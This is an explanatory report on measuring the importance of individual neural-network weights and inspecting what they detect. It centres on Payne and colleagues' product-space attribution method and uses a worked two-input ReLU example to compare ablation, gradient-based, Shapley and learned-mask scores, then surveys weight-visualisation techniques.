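# Finding out what a neural network's important weights detect, and combining this with input and feature attribution

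## What is the proposal, and what must a reader know to judge it?

An artificial neural network uses numbers called parameters to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output. Most parameters are weights, which multiply the signals passing through the network. The rest are biases, which the network adds to those signals. Training sets these values, rather than an engineer, so nobody can look up what any one of the millions of weights in a large network is for. Attribution methods help by scoring each part of the input or network on how much it contributed to an output, but a high score shows only that a weight is important, not what it does.

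In *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, a paper for the 2024 International Conference on Pattern Recognition, Payne, Patrick and Fernandez developed a method for scoring a network's weights and biases. Under future work, they suggest that it may become possible to "visualize the semantic effect and role of the model's important parameters" by looking at the kinds of features those parameters extract. A feature here is a property of the input, such as an edge or a digit, to which some part of the network responds. They add that combining this inspection with attributions to the input and to features "may give us a broader understanding of model attention". The paper contains no experiments on either idea, but it does test the ranking of weights by score. When the researchers set high-scoring weights in image classifiers to zero, performance fell faster, for several of their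 scores, than when they zeroed weights at random.

The input-attribution part of the proposal already existed. *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions*, by Payne, Patrick and Fernandez, scores each colour channel of every pixel in a photograph and leaves the extension to the network's filters for later. Payne's dissertation, *Leveraging Latent Fields for Accurately Attributing Model Behavior*, brings inputs and parameters under one framework. Its abstract lists training and unlearning (making a network lose something it has learned) among the uses, but doesn't mention inspecting what important weights detect. The evidence on the proposal therefore has to come from other groups, who carried out parts of it for other reasons.

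### A network small enough to work by hand

The vocabulary is easiest to pick up from a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one output, y:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(2x1 − 3x2)
- y = 2h1 − h2

h1 and h2 are units. A unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias (zero throughout this example) and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. Here that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network has six weights. The weights into h1 are 1 and 1, those into h2 are 2 and −3, and those from h1 and h2 to the output are 2 and −1.

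If x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the first unit computes 2 + 1 = 3 and the second computes 4 − 3 = 1. Both results are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The values 3 and 1 are the units' activations on this input. A different input would give different activations with the same six weights.

In a network this small, it is easy to see what each unit responds to. The activation of h1 is the sum of the two inputs when that sum is positive. h2 stays at zero until x1 is more than 1.5 times x2, then grows with the excess. A bias would shift such a threshold. The textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* gives the example of a unit ReLU(x + y − 1) whose inputs are always 0 or 1. The sum outweighs the bias of −1 only when both inputs are 1, so the unit detects "x and y". Without the bias, it would also respond to either input alone.

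Networks for images usually arrange their weights in filters. A filter is a small block of weights that the network slides across the image, computing one weighted sum at each position. In lecture slides for a University of Washington course, Desai and Li (2025) use the example of a filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels in three colour channels. It has 75 weights and a bias, and sliding it over an image of 32 by 32 pixels produces a 28 by 28 grid of activations, called a feature map. Each of the 75 weights is used to compute all 784 activations, so a weight, unlike an activation, has no location in the image. This is one reason why interpreting weights needs help from attributions to the input.

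Payne and colleagues studied convolutional networks of this kind. They often write "neuron" where they mean a single weight or bias, and they describe features as "extracted by these parameters". Strictly, a single weight can't extract a feature, because it only multiplies one signal by one number. A unit or a whole filter responds to an edge or a digit, so inspecting a weight means inspecting the units it connects or the filter it belongs to.

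Nearly all of this literature uses gradients and ablation to measure whether a part of a network matters. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one number in the network changes slightly. If the weight from x1 to h1 goes from 1 to 1.01, h1 rises from 3 to 3.02 and the output from 5 to 5.04, so the gradient of the output with respect to that weight is 4. Ablation is cruder. It removes the part, usually by setting it to zero, and measures the change in output. Setting the same weight to zero lowers h1 from 3 to 1 and the output from 5 to 1, a drop of 4.

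The two tests agree about that weight but disagree about the input x1. A small increase in x1 raises the output through h1 and lowers it by the same amount through h2, so the gradient is zero. But when x1 is set to zero, h2 shuts off, h1 falls to 1 and the output drops from 5 to 2. Removing x1 therefore changes the output, even though small changes around its current value do not. To judge a claim that some part of a network is important, a reader must know which test was used.

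### Attribution to inputs, features and weights

Payne and colleagues distinguish attributions by what they score. Input attribution scores pixels, or tokens in a language model (the words and word fragments into which the text is cut), to find which parts of a particular input the output depended on. What they call intermediate feature attribution scores the activations inside the network to find which internal signals contributed to the output. Parameter attribution scores the weights and biases to find which of these fixed numbers the network needs to produce a particular output, or outputs of that kind.

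In the small network, ablation gives a score to each input, unit and weight, equal to how much the output falls when that part is removed. Removing x1 lowers the output by 3, and removing x2 lowers it by 5. The unit h1 scores 6, and h2 scores −1 because removing it raises the output by 1, to 6. The scores for the six weights are in the table below.

Payne and colleagues treat input and feature attribution as one problem because they see feature maps as only transformed versions of the input. They regard parameters as a different class of object that needs its own theory. They also object to older methods that score a weight by pooling the scores of the signals around it, arguing that the result is still a feature attribution.

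Terms vary between papers, and the different uses of "feature attribution" are likely to cause confusion. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) use it for scores on the input, which Payne and colleagues would call input attribution. They use "component attribution" for scores on anything inside the network, from single neurons to whole layers. They also include attribution to training examples, which the 2024 proposal leaves out.

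Zhang and colleagues also argue for using the kinds of attribution together. They give a hypothetical example in which attribution to the input shows no sign that a model relies on a sensitive property, such as a person's sex, but attribution to components finds a group of neurons that encode a biased pattern. Their questions for future research include how to combine the methods and when the methods might contradict one another. Two groups have therefore independently recommended the combination, but neither has tried it.

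There are two reasons to study weights, even though activations are easier to watch. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that activations are the inputs and outputs of a computation, and that understanding them deeply requires understanding the computation too. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* adds that a weight describes the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where the two occur. In the small network, h1 counts double towards the output for every input, whereas h1 = 3 only for inputs with a particular total. Being able to read weights would therefore tell us about cases that nobody has run yet, though the same article warns that in practice one neuron's activation often serves several features at once.

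### Two meanings of "attention"

Payne and colleagues do not define "model attention", but the natural reading is that a model attends to whatever its output depends on. This is close to the usage in a computer-vision paper they cite on "top-down neural attention", where the term has to do with the image regions that support a classification. They cannot mean attention in the sense used for language models, because their experiments use ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, convolutional image classifiers without attention layers.

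A network can attend, in the wider sense of the word, to surprising features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that image models have recognised elephants by the texture of their hide more than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

The narrower sense applies to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer contains attention layers, which move information from one token position to another. For each pair of positions, such a layer computes an amount called an attention weight. Despite their name, attention weights are activations, which the layer computes afresh for each text using fixed parameters. A transformer's output depends on much besides these weights, and Sharkey and colleagues caution that studying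 them can mislead. This report therefore uses "what the model attends to" in the wider sense from here on, for both transformers and image classifiers.

### What a reading has to supply

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as having knowledge that lets one predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve a practical goal such as controlling it. By this standard, a plausible explanation of a weight is worth little until it has passed a test.

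Someone using the proposed method to check whether a classifier has the fisherman problem would first rank the weights for the class "fish" by importance. Inspection would then have to show that some of the top weights belong to filters that respond to fingers, and input attribution on a given photograph would have to locate the evidence at the hand rather than the fins. Together, these findings should yield a testable prediction, for instance that the "fish" score will drop when someone paints out the fingers and leaves the fish untouched. If the score doesn't drop, the interpretation was wrong or incomplete, even if the pictures looked convincing.

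The pictures can be too convincing. In their companion paper on input attribution, Payne and colleagues criticise the common practice of multiplying an attribution map by the original photograph before displaying it. The result resembles the photograph whatever the attribution scores are, so a viewer may mistake the outline of the fish for a finding about the model.

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as decomposing a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating those descriptions. The ranking and inspection in the 2024 proposal address the first two steps. The proposal's two sentences don't include a validation step, so anyone who takes it up has to add one.

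The list below ranks the small network's six weights by how much the output of 5 changes when each is set to zero. It shows how much we can learn from a ranking alone.

| Weight | Value | Output without it | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to y | 2 | −1 | 6 |
| x1 to h1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| x2 to h2 | −3 | 2 | 3 |
| x2 to h1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| x1 to h2 | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| h2 to y | −1 | 6 | −1 |

The last column is a complete ranking, but it supplies only the first item. It doesn't show that h1 computes a total, or that the third weight matters because it suppresses a unit that would otherwise subtract from the output, which is a very different role from that of the two weights above it. Here a reader can work out both facts from the formulas, because the inputs have names and there are only two units. In a real network, the third-ranked weight might connect channel 208 of one layer to channel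 342 of another, with no label on either. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. Every weight, activation and gradient can be inspected, but it is difficult to determine what the numbers represent.

A correct description of the top-ranked weight can mislead a reader who stops there. That weight runs from h1 to y, and h1 responds to the total of the inputs, but the output does not always follow that total. A failed prediction shows this. If the output followed the total, raising x1 from 2 to 3 would raise the total by 1 and the output by 2, from 5 to 7. Instead, h1 becomes 4, h2 becomes 3, and the output stays at 8 − 3 = 5. The description of h1 is correct but leaves out the two lowest-ranked weights, through which x1 cancels everything it adds through h1.

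## How is the importance of a weight measured?

Ablation produced the ranking of the small network's six weights. Other measures rank the same weights differently, so the choice of measure determines which parts of a network someone inspects. The measures differ in how much computation they need and in the size of the change they consider, from a tiny adjustment of the weight to its complete removal. Several well-known measures score only the units that the weights feed, not single weights.

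### Removing weights one at a time

An ablation score involves no approximation, but it takes a lot of computation because every weight needs its own run of the network on every input. An image classifier with millions of weights needs millions of runs per photograph.

Removing weights one at a time also gives an incomplete measure of their importance. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effects of a network's parts need not add up. A complete causal account would have to test every combination of removals, which takes 2^n runs for n parts. Six weights need 64 runs, and a few hundred weights would need too many to be feasible.

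The effect of removing two weights together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In the small network with input (x1, x2) = (2, 1), removing the weight from x1 to h2 raises the output by 1, and so does removing the weight from h2 to y. Removing both also raises it by 1, not 2, because either removal alone cuts h2 out. The combined effect can also be larger than the sum. If two weights are redundant, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero, even though removing both would make the network perform worse.

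Ablation also requires choosing a replacement for the removed part. Researchers who ablate an activation often replace it with the same unit's activation on a different input. This doesn't work for a weight, which has the same value for every input, so researchers usually set it to zero.

### Gradients and weight times gradient

Gradients take much less computation, because a single backward pass, which works from the output back through the layers, gives the gradient for every weight. The simplest gradient-based score is the absolute value of the weight's gradient.

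Scoring a weight over many inputs means combining its gradients, and plain averaging can hide a weight that matters. The output's gradient with respect to the weight from x1 to h1 is 4 on the input (2, 1) and −4 on the input (−2, 3), so the average is zero. *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Though Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity* (Muriithi, Thapar and Berndt, 2026) avoids this by using the root mean square of the gradients, which is 4 here. Parameter-space saliency maps, covered in the later section on image classifiers, use absolute gradients pooled over each filter.

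A large gradient shows that the output is sensitive to a weight, but the weight may still contribute little. For example, removing a weight whose value is already zero changes nothing, even if its gradient is large. Multiplying a weight by its gradient accounts for this, because the product estimates how much the output would fall if the weight were removed. The estimate is exact if the output changes at a constant rate as the weight shrinks to zero.

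*Weight-Space Mixture-of-Experts for Implicit Neural Representation Classification* (Janik and Byra, 2026) ranks weights by their importance for a class, using the absolute value of this product. It stores each picture as the weights of its own small network and gives those weights to a classifier as input, so strictly speaking this is input attribution. The same formula works for the weights of the network being explained, as the table shows for the input (2, 1).

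| Weight | Value | Gradient | Weight × gradient | Output lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to y | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| x1 to h1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x2 to h2 | −3 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| x2 to h1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 to h2 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| h2 to y | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The product matches ablation for five of the six weights. The exception is the weight from x1 to h2, whose product of −4 predicts that removal will raise the output from 5 to 9, when it only rises to 6. On this input, h2 receives 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. As the weight shrinks from 2 to 1.5, that sum falls to zero and the output rises from 5 to 6, as the gradient predicts. Below 1.5 the sum is negative, so the ReLU holds h2 at zero and the output stops changing. The prediction of 9 would be right only if h2 could fall to −3. As a result, this weight ranks joint second by the absolute value of the product but joint last by the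 size of its effect on removal.

A weight can also be important when its gradient is zero. If x1 and x2 are both 1, h2 receives 2 − 3 = −1 and stays off, so every weight into it has a gradient of zero. But the weight of −3 keeps h2 off, and removing it raises h2 to 2 and lowers the output from 4 to 2.

The same problem appears in real networks. Arora and colleagues warn that gradient-based scores can be unreliable estimates of an intervention's effect, and the pixel results in Payne and colleagues' companion paper on input attribution support this. Payne and colleagues scored the pixels of the CIFAR-10 test pictures with several methods and computed how well the scores correlated with the effect of blanking pixels out. The correlation was 0.13 for a method that removes pixels, 0.14 for one that shuffles them, 0.05 for integrated gradients and 0.03 for the plain gradient. The first two methods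 had an advantage because the test resembles what they do, yet none of the correlations is high. The four measures that Payne and colleagues later carried over to weights had correlations between roughly zero and 0.04.

Muriithi and colleagues found a similar limit when they changed weights instead of pixels. They trained a small network to tell an inner disc from the ring around it, then used gradients to find a joint change to all the weights that should rotate the learned function. The function rotated as predicted when they recomputed the direction of change at every step, but drifted away from the prediction when they kept following the first direction. This drift was far larger after training than before. A gradient at one setting of the weights is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a large change, and setting a weight to zero is often a large change.

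### Scores that belong to units

Averaging gradients over a range of inputs is one remedy for the weakness of a single gradient. Integrated gradients, originally a method for scoring pixels, averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input. It then multiplies each pixel's average by how much that pixel changed. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that the case for the method rests on axioms, desirable properties that other methods supposedly lack. Arora and colleagues cite a result that weakens this case by showing that methods satisfying two common axioms can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes near a given input.

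Conductance applies the same idea inside the network by measuring how much of the integrated gradient flows through a given unit. In the small network, moving from (0, 0) to (2, 1) takes h1 from 0 to 3. Each increase of 1 in h1 adds 2 to the output, so the conductance of h1 is 6. Similarly, the conductance of h2 is −1. Neuron integrated gradients is a closely related method that is easier to compute on large networks.

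Payne and colleagues count these pooled scores as feature attributions. They also object that the scores hold only for one path through the input space and don't account for what would happen if the weights had other values. The small network supports their objection to pooling, because the calculation gives h1 a single score of 6 without dividing it among the two weights leading into h1 and the one leading out.

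The objection matters less for inspection. Finding out what an important weight detects requires looking at a unit or a filter anyway, and a ranking of units may be enough for that. A ranking of weights is more useful when several weights connect to one unit and only some of them matter.

Neuron Shapley, which Payne and colleagues describe as similar to their own approach, deals with the problem of combinations instead. A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is a part's average contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. In the small network, adding the weight from x1 to h1 raises the output by 4 if the weight from h1 to y is already there, and by nothing otherwise. The weight from h1 to y comes earlier in half of the orders, so the weight from x1 to h1 has a Shapley value of 2, compared with an ablation score of 4. The Shapley values of all six weights add up to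 5, the network's output. The ablation scores add up to 13, because ablation counts the full effect for every weight it depends on.

Fairer scores take more computation. Six weights can be added in 720 different orders, and the number of orders grows factorially with the number of weights. Neuron Shapley therefore estimates the averages from samples. It uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm, a standard technique for deciding which of many options to test further. Payne and colleagues consider such search-based methods effective for specific purposes but less flexible and less intuitive than their own.

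### Learning which parts to keep

A more recent approach trains the scores directly. It gives each part of the network a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the part's signal gets through, and adjusts the masks so that the network still does its task with as few parts as possible. Older versions are hard to tune because they need a penalty that pushes masks towards zero, and they need a new training run for each number of parts to keep.

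Matryoshka Attribution, the method that Arora and colleagues propose, learns a single ordering for all sizes. Every part starts with a score of zero, and the weights of the language model stay frozen. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a random budget k, the number of parts to keep, and a pair of texts. One is the text of interest, and the other is a variant with a different correct answer.
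2. It adds the same constant to every score and passes the results through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It chooses the constant so that the resulting masks add up to k.
3. It runs the model on the text of interest. Each part's signal is a blend of its own value and the value it takes on the variant, in proportions that the mask sets.
4. It measures how well the model still gives the original answer and adjusts the scores by gradient descent to improve this.

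Suppose three parts have scores of 2, 0 and −2. Their masks are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 with a budget of 1, and about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 with a budget of 2. Every mask rises with the budget and their order never changes, so the sets of kept parts are nested, like the Russian dolls in the name.

Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the method's expected scores are a version of integrated gradients, which is a gradient-based scoring method. Any advantage the method has must therefore come from further training, which lets each score depend on which other parts of the network have already been removed.

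Matryoshka Attribution was tested on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which combines four language models with tasks such as arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and picking the right name to complete a sentence. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked parts of the model, replaces the rest with their values on the variant text, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. It repeats this while keeping different numbers of parts and reports the area under the resulting curve. Matryoshka Attribution averaged 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the next entry.

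The benchmark's score has no upper limit, because the model's preference can grow beyond its original strength once opposing parts are gone. A score almost three times as high therefore doesn't mean the ranking is almost three times as accurate. Arora and colleagues also note that large sets of parts dominate the score, and that even a random order scores about 0.25. They propose a second score in which small sets count for more, and report that their method also does well on it.

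The winning entry ranked connections between large parts of the model, such as attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), rather than single weights. The benchmark result is therefore good evidence that learned masks find parts that matter, but it doesn't test a ranking of weights.

Research on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weight matrices into simpler pieces, has moved in the same direction. The first such method used gradient-based attribution to decide which pieces mattered, as Goodfire describes. Its successor instead learns which pieces the network can do without.

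### The 2024 method

Payne and colleagues keep the gradient but average it over two things at once, the inputs and the values of the weight. Their basic score for a weight w is:

score(w) = average of ∂F/∂w at (x, w′), for x in S_x and w′ in S_w

F is the network's output, and ∂F/∂w is its gradient with respect to the weight. S_x is a set of inputs, such as the training set or all training pictures of one class. S_w is a ball of values around the trained value. For a single weight w and a radius r, the ball is the interval from w − r to w + r. The method can also treat a whole filter as one object, in which case the ball has as many dimensions as the filter has weights. The product space in the paper's title is the set of all pairs (x, w′).

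Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so the researchers estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. They randomly draw inputs from S_x and weight values from S_w, compute the gradient at the sampled pairs and take the mean.

Varying a weight can reveal an effect that the gradient at its trained value misses. When x1 and x2 are both 1, the weight from x2 to h2, whose trained value is −3, keeps h2 off and has a gradient of zero. A ball of radius 2 around −3 runs from −5 to −1. The unit switches on once the weight exceeds −2, which it does in a quarter of the ball. The gradient there is −1, so the average gradient over the ball is −0.25.

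The mean is one of four measures that Payne and colleagues reuse from their work on pixels. The table gives each measure's definition and its values for the weight from x1 to h1 on the input (2, 1), for balls of radius 1 and 3.

| Measure | What it computes | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | mean of the sampled gradients | 4 | 3 |
| Gradient variance | mean squared gradient minus the square of the mean | 0 | 3 |
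| Stability | mean cosine of the angle between each sampled gradient and the step from the trained value to the sampled one | 0 | 0.25 |
| Consistency | mean cosine of the angle between each sampled gradient and the gradient at the trained value | 1 | 0.75 |

Within radius 1, the weight runs from 0 to 2, h1 is always on and the gradient is always 4. Within radius 3, the weight runs from −2 to 4. In the quarter of that range below −0.5, h1 is off and the gradient is zero, which lowers the mean and adds some variance. For a single weight, the cosine is 1 if the two numbers have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. The table uses a cosine of 0 where the gradient is zero.

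Despite its name, the first measure no longer involves a path or a baseline. Gradient variance can detect weights that the first measure misses. For the two inputs with gradients of 4 and −4, the mean is zero but the variance is 16. Gradients around a peak point back towards it, so a stability near −1 suggests that the trained weight is at a local maximum of the output. Consistency measures whether the gradient at the trained value is typical of those at nearby values.

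Payne and colleagues score a filter or a layer by averaging the scores of its weights. They warn that positive and negative scores can cancel out and hide the filter's true effect.

### The pruning tests

Payne and colleagues tested the four measures by pruning, setting a growing share of the weights and biases to zero. If the weights a measure ranks highest are important, removing them first should hurt performance faster than removing weights at random. If performance declines more slowly than with random removal, the top-ranked weights are unimportant.

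They trained a ResNet-18 for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used a pretrained ResNet-34 for ImageNet, a much larger collection. They sampled 32 inputs and 32 parameter values, which gives 1,024 gradients per weight if every input is paired with every value, and tried three radii. They removed the same proportion of weights from every layer except the last. They measured performance by the F1 score on test pictures, which ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false detections, and averaged it over ten repetitions.

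Integrated gradients and gradient variance identified important weights at all three radii. Stability identified important weights at large radii but unimportant ones at small radii, while consistency seemed useful only at large radii. The trends were the same on both datasets, and larger samples generally gave better rankings. The results at large radii may be less reliable, because the number of samples needed for a good estimate rises exponentially with the radius, according to the companion paper by Payne and colleagues.

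The researchers also restricted S_x to pictures of one class. When they pruned the ResNet-18 using the resulting scores, that class's F1 fell to zero while the overall F1 stayed at about 0.60. They suggest this method could make a network unlearn a class. This result is also the most relevant to interpreting weights, because it suggests that some weights matter much more to one class than to others.

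The separation was far from clean, though. Losing one class of ten can lower the mean score across classes by at most 0.1, so scores on the other nine classes must have fallen too, unless the intact network scored only about 0.7. The main paper also shows only the two most selective runs, and the rest are in a supplement.

All these tests compared the rankings with random pruning, which is easy to beat. Zeroing a weight that is already close to zero does almost nothing, so any score that tends to favour large weights could do better than a random choice. The tests show that the four measures contain information about importance, but they don't show that using 1,024 gradients is better than using one gradient multiplied by the weight, or the size of the weight alone.

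The order of removal is also a problem. Payne and colleagues pruned from the highest value downwards and left the reverse order for future work. With a signed measure such as integrated gradients, this order puts weights with strongly negative gradients last. In the small network, using the plain gradients for the input (2, 1), the weight from x2 to h2 would be removed fifth of six, because its gradient is −1. But the weight is also negative, and removing it lowers the output by 3, the third-largest drop. The sign of a gradient shows whether the output rises or falls when a weight increases. Removing a weight increases it if it is negative and decreases it if it is positive, but the score leaves out the weight's sign.

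A separate experiment compared the distributions of the scores in trained and untrained copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and three other small image datasets, using 10 inputs, 20 parameter values and two widely separated radii. Consistency clearly distinguished trained networks from untrained ones at both radii. Stability differed visibly only on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1. The integrated gradients looked as if they followed a bell-shaped Student's t-distribution, and the gradient variances a gamma distribution, which has a long tail of high values. The researchers did not fit these curves to the data. The experiment shows that training changes the scores, as it should if they measure learned importance, but training could also change them for reasons unrelated to importance.

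### Rescaling a unit

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. Suppose we multiply both weights into h1 by 10 and divide the weight from h1 to y by 10. For the input (2, 1), h1 becomes 30 instead of 3, the outgoing weight becomes 0.2 instead of 2, and h1 still contributes 6 to the output. Its contribution also stays the same for every other input, because multiplying ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. If h1 had a bias, it would also have to be multiplied by 10.

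Muriithi and colleagues note that such rescaling leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged but alters its gradients. The extension below to the 2024 method is this report's own. The table gives the scores of two weights before and after the rescaling.

| Score | x1 to h1, before | x1 to h1, after | h1 to y, before | h1 to y, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the weight | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
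| Gradient | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 30 |
| Weight × gradient | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Output lost on removal | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Mean gradient, radius 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 30 |
| Mean gradient, radius 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 30 |

Ablation and weight times gradient each give the same scores for both versions. But the gradient falls by a factor of 10 for the incoming weight and rises by the same factor for the outgoing one, which reverses the ranking of the two weights.

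Averaging over a ball doesn't help. Let c be the factor that multiplies the incoming weights. Moving an incoming weight by some amount in the rescaled network has the same effect as moving it by 1/c of that amount in the original, and every gradient is 1/c of what it was. It follows that:

mean gradient after rescaling, radius r = (1/c) × mean gradient before rescaling, radius r/c

With c = 10 and a radius of 3, the ball around the rescaled weight covers only what a radius of 0.3 covered before. It no longer reaches the region where h1 switches off, so the mean gradient is 4 on the original scale and 0.4 after dividing by 10. A radius of 30 would restore the original coverage, but the mean would be 0.3, a tenth of the original 3. Gradient variance changes even more, by a factor of 1/c². Stability and consistency depend only on directions, so dividing every gradient by 10 does not change them,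 but they still change because a fixed radius now covers less. At radius 3, consistency rises from 0.75 to 1 although the network behaves the same.

In the pruning tests, Payne and colleagues removed the same proportion of weights from every layer, so that a layer with small weights wouldn't account for most of the weights removed. Within a layer, however, rescaling a single unit can still move its weights up or down the ranking. One could measure how much this affects real rankings by rescaling some units of a trained network at random, recomputing the scores and comparing the two rankings.

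It seems possible to fix this by making the radius a fixed fraction of the weight's own size and multiplying the mean gradient by the weight. The factors of c would then cancel. Muriithi and colleagues make a comparable correction when they scale the change in each parameter by how sensitive the output is to it. Without such a correction, the top-ranked weight could be the link from x1 to h1 in one network and the link from h1 to y in another, even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

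## How can one see what an important weight detects?

After a ranking has identified an important weight, one still has to work out what it does by inspecting the two units it connects. This means finding what each unit responds to and whether the weight raises or lowers the downstream unit's activation. In a convolutional network, the weight's position in its filter also matters.

First-layer filters are the easiest to interpret because their inputs are the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so one can display a filter's weights as a small colour picture of the pattern it responds to. For example, a filter with weights 1, 1, −1 and −1 across a row of four pixels looks like an edge that is bright on the left and dark on the right, and it responds to that edge. A patch containing the edge, with values 1, 1, 0 and 0, gives a sum of 2. A uniformly bright patch gives 0, and a patch that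 is dark on the left and bright on the right gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0.

In deeper layers, a unit's inputs are the activations of other units, often in hundreds of channels. Printing the weights on those inputs gives a grid of numbers but doesn't show what each channel represents.

### Reading a weight from both ends

*Visualizing Weights* describes how to put such weights in context. The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four indices: horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. Fixing the two channels leaves a small grid that shows where the upstream signal raises the downstream unit's activation and where it lowers it. The researchers pair this grid with a picture of what each of the two units responds to. They compare the process to reverse engineering a program, with the pictures serving as variable names.

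One of their examples is a unit that responds to cars in InceptionV1, an older image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. The unit's weights favour windows in the upper part of the filter and wheels in the lower part. The invented numbers below show how such a unit can work. The filter has two rows, each input channel is 1 where its feature is present and 0 elsewhere, and the bias is −5.

| Upstream feature | Weight in the top row | Weight in the bottom row |
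|---|---|---|
| Window | 4 | −2 |
| Wheel | −2 | 4 |

A window above a wheel gives 4 + 4 − 5 = 3, so the unit fires. A window alone gives 4 − 5 = −1, and an upside-down car, with the wheel above the window, gives −2 − 2 − 5 = −9. ReLU turns both of these into zero. The wheel channel has a weight of 4 at the bottom, where a wheel is evidence for a car, and −2 at the top, where a wheel is evidence against one. Interpreting a weight therefore requires knowing its position as well as its input channel.

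The example also shows how a ranking can affect which weights people inspect. On the upright car, setting either positive weight to zero stops the unit from activating, while setting either negative weight to zero changes nothing because the signals those weights multiply are zero. A ranking computed only on ordinary photographs of cars would therefore put the negative weights last, and nobody would look at them.

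To make the pictures of the car unit, the researchers used all the weights at one position of the filter together. These weights define a direction in the activation space of the layer below, and a single picture can show what that direction responds to. This gives a compact overview of a filter, but one picture isn't enough when a position responds to several very different things.

The researchers usually inspect the connections with the largest weights. This leaves out many small weights, and they say they don't know how much of the explanation those weights contain. The 2024 proposal would add an importance score to their method, which is a better basis for choosing connections because a large weight on a channel that is nearly always inactive contributes little to the output.

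### Weights across several layers

Some connections only make sense across two or more layers. For these, *Visualizing Weights* multiplies the weight matrices of neighbouring layers, ignoring the non-linear functions in between, to get "expanded weights". In practice, the researchers compute these as gradients through a version of the network in which linear operations replace the non-linear ones.

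For example, the strongest weights into one unit of InceptionV1 come from five units that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that together these connections respond to an absence of colour in the centre. Expanded weights also help to skip bottleneck layers, which compress the signal into a few channels. A channel in such a layer often responds to several unrelated features, so its own picture is hard to interpret.

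Ignoring the non-linear functions can produce a wrong answer, though. In the small two-input network from the earlier sections, the expanded weight from x1 to the output is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, so x1 appears to have no influence. The expanded weight from x2 is 1 × 2 + (−3) × (−1) = 5. Both weights are correct for small changes around the input (2, 1), where both units are on. But at (1, 1) the unit h2 is off, and a small increase in x1 raises the output at a rate of 2.

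The same thing happens in InceptionV1. Its boundary detectors respond to a change between fine texture and smooth areas, in either direction. A unit two layers back that responds to fine texture excites a boundary detector in some contexts and inhibits it in others. These effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the two units appear unconnected. The article suggests computing the gradient on a particular image instead, or finding the most that one unit can ever excite the other. The first remedy amounts to an attribution for one input, so reading weights over several layers already requires some of the combination of weights and attribution that Payne and colleagues had in mind.

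Size is another obstacle, because a filter in a deep layer can have thousands of weights. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a large table of weights with a few patterns, called factors, and how much each unit uses each one. The researchers applied it to six units that respond where fine texture borders a smooth area. Two factors, one for high-frequency texture and one for low-frequency texture, account for much of what the six units do, and the units differ in how they arrange the two in space. Each factor is a mixture of upstream units, and the three largest amounts in the high-frequency factor are 0.93, 0.73 and 0.66.

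Factors can be harder to interpret than units. For a boundary detector, the basic version of the method puts both directions of change into one factor. Also, ReLU acts on units, not factors, so a description in terms of factors soon becomes complicated.

All these techniques depend on correct labels for the units. If the "wheel" unit in fact responds to any dark circle, the interpretation of every weight attached to it is wrong.

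### Synthesising an image that excites a unit

Feature visualisation labels a unit by constructing an image that makes it respond strongly. If f(x) is the unit's activation on an image x, the aim is to find the x that maximises f while the network's parameters stay fixed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update rule for doing this by gradient ascent:

x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

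Here η is the step size. The procedure usually runs as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on it and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel.
3. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps or until the activation stops rising.

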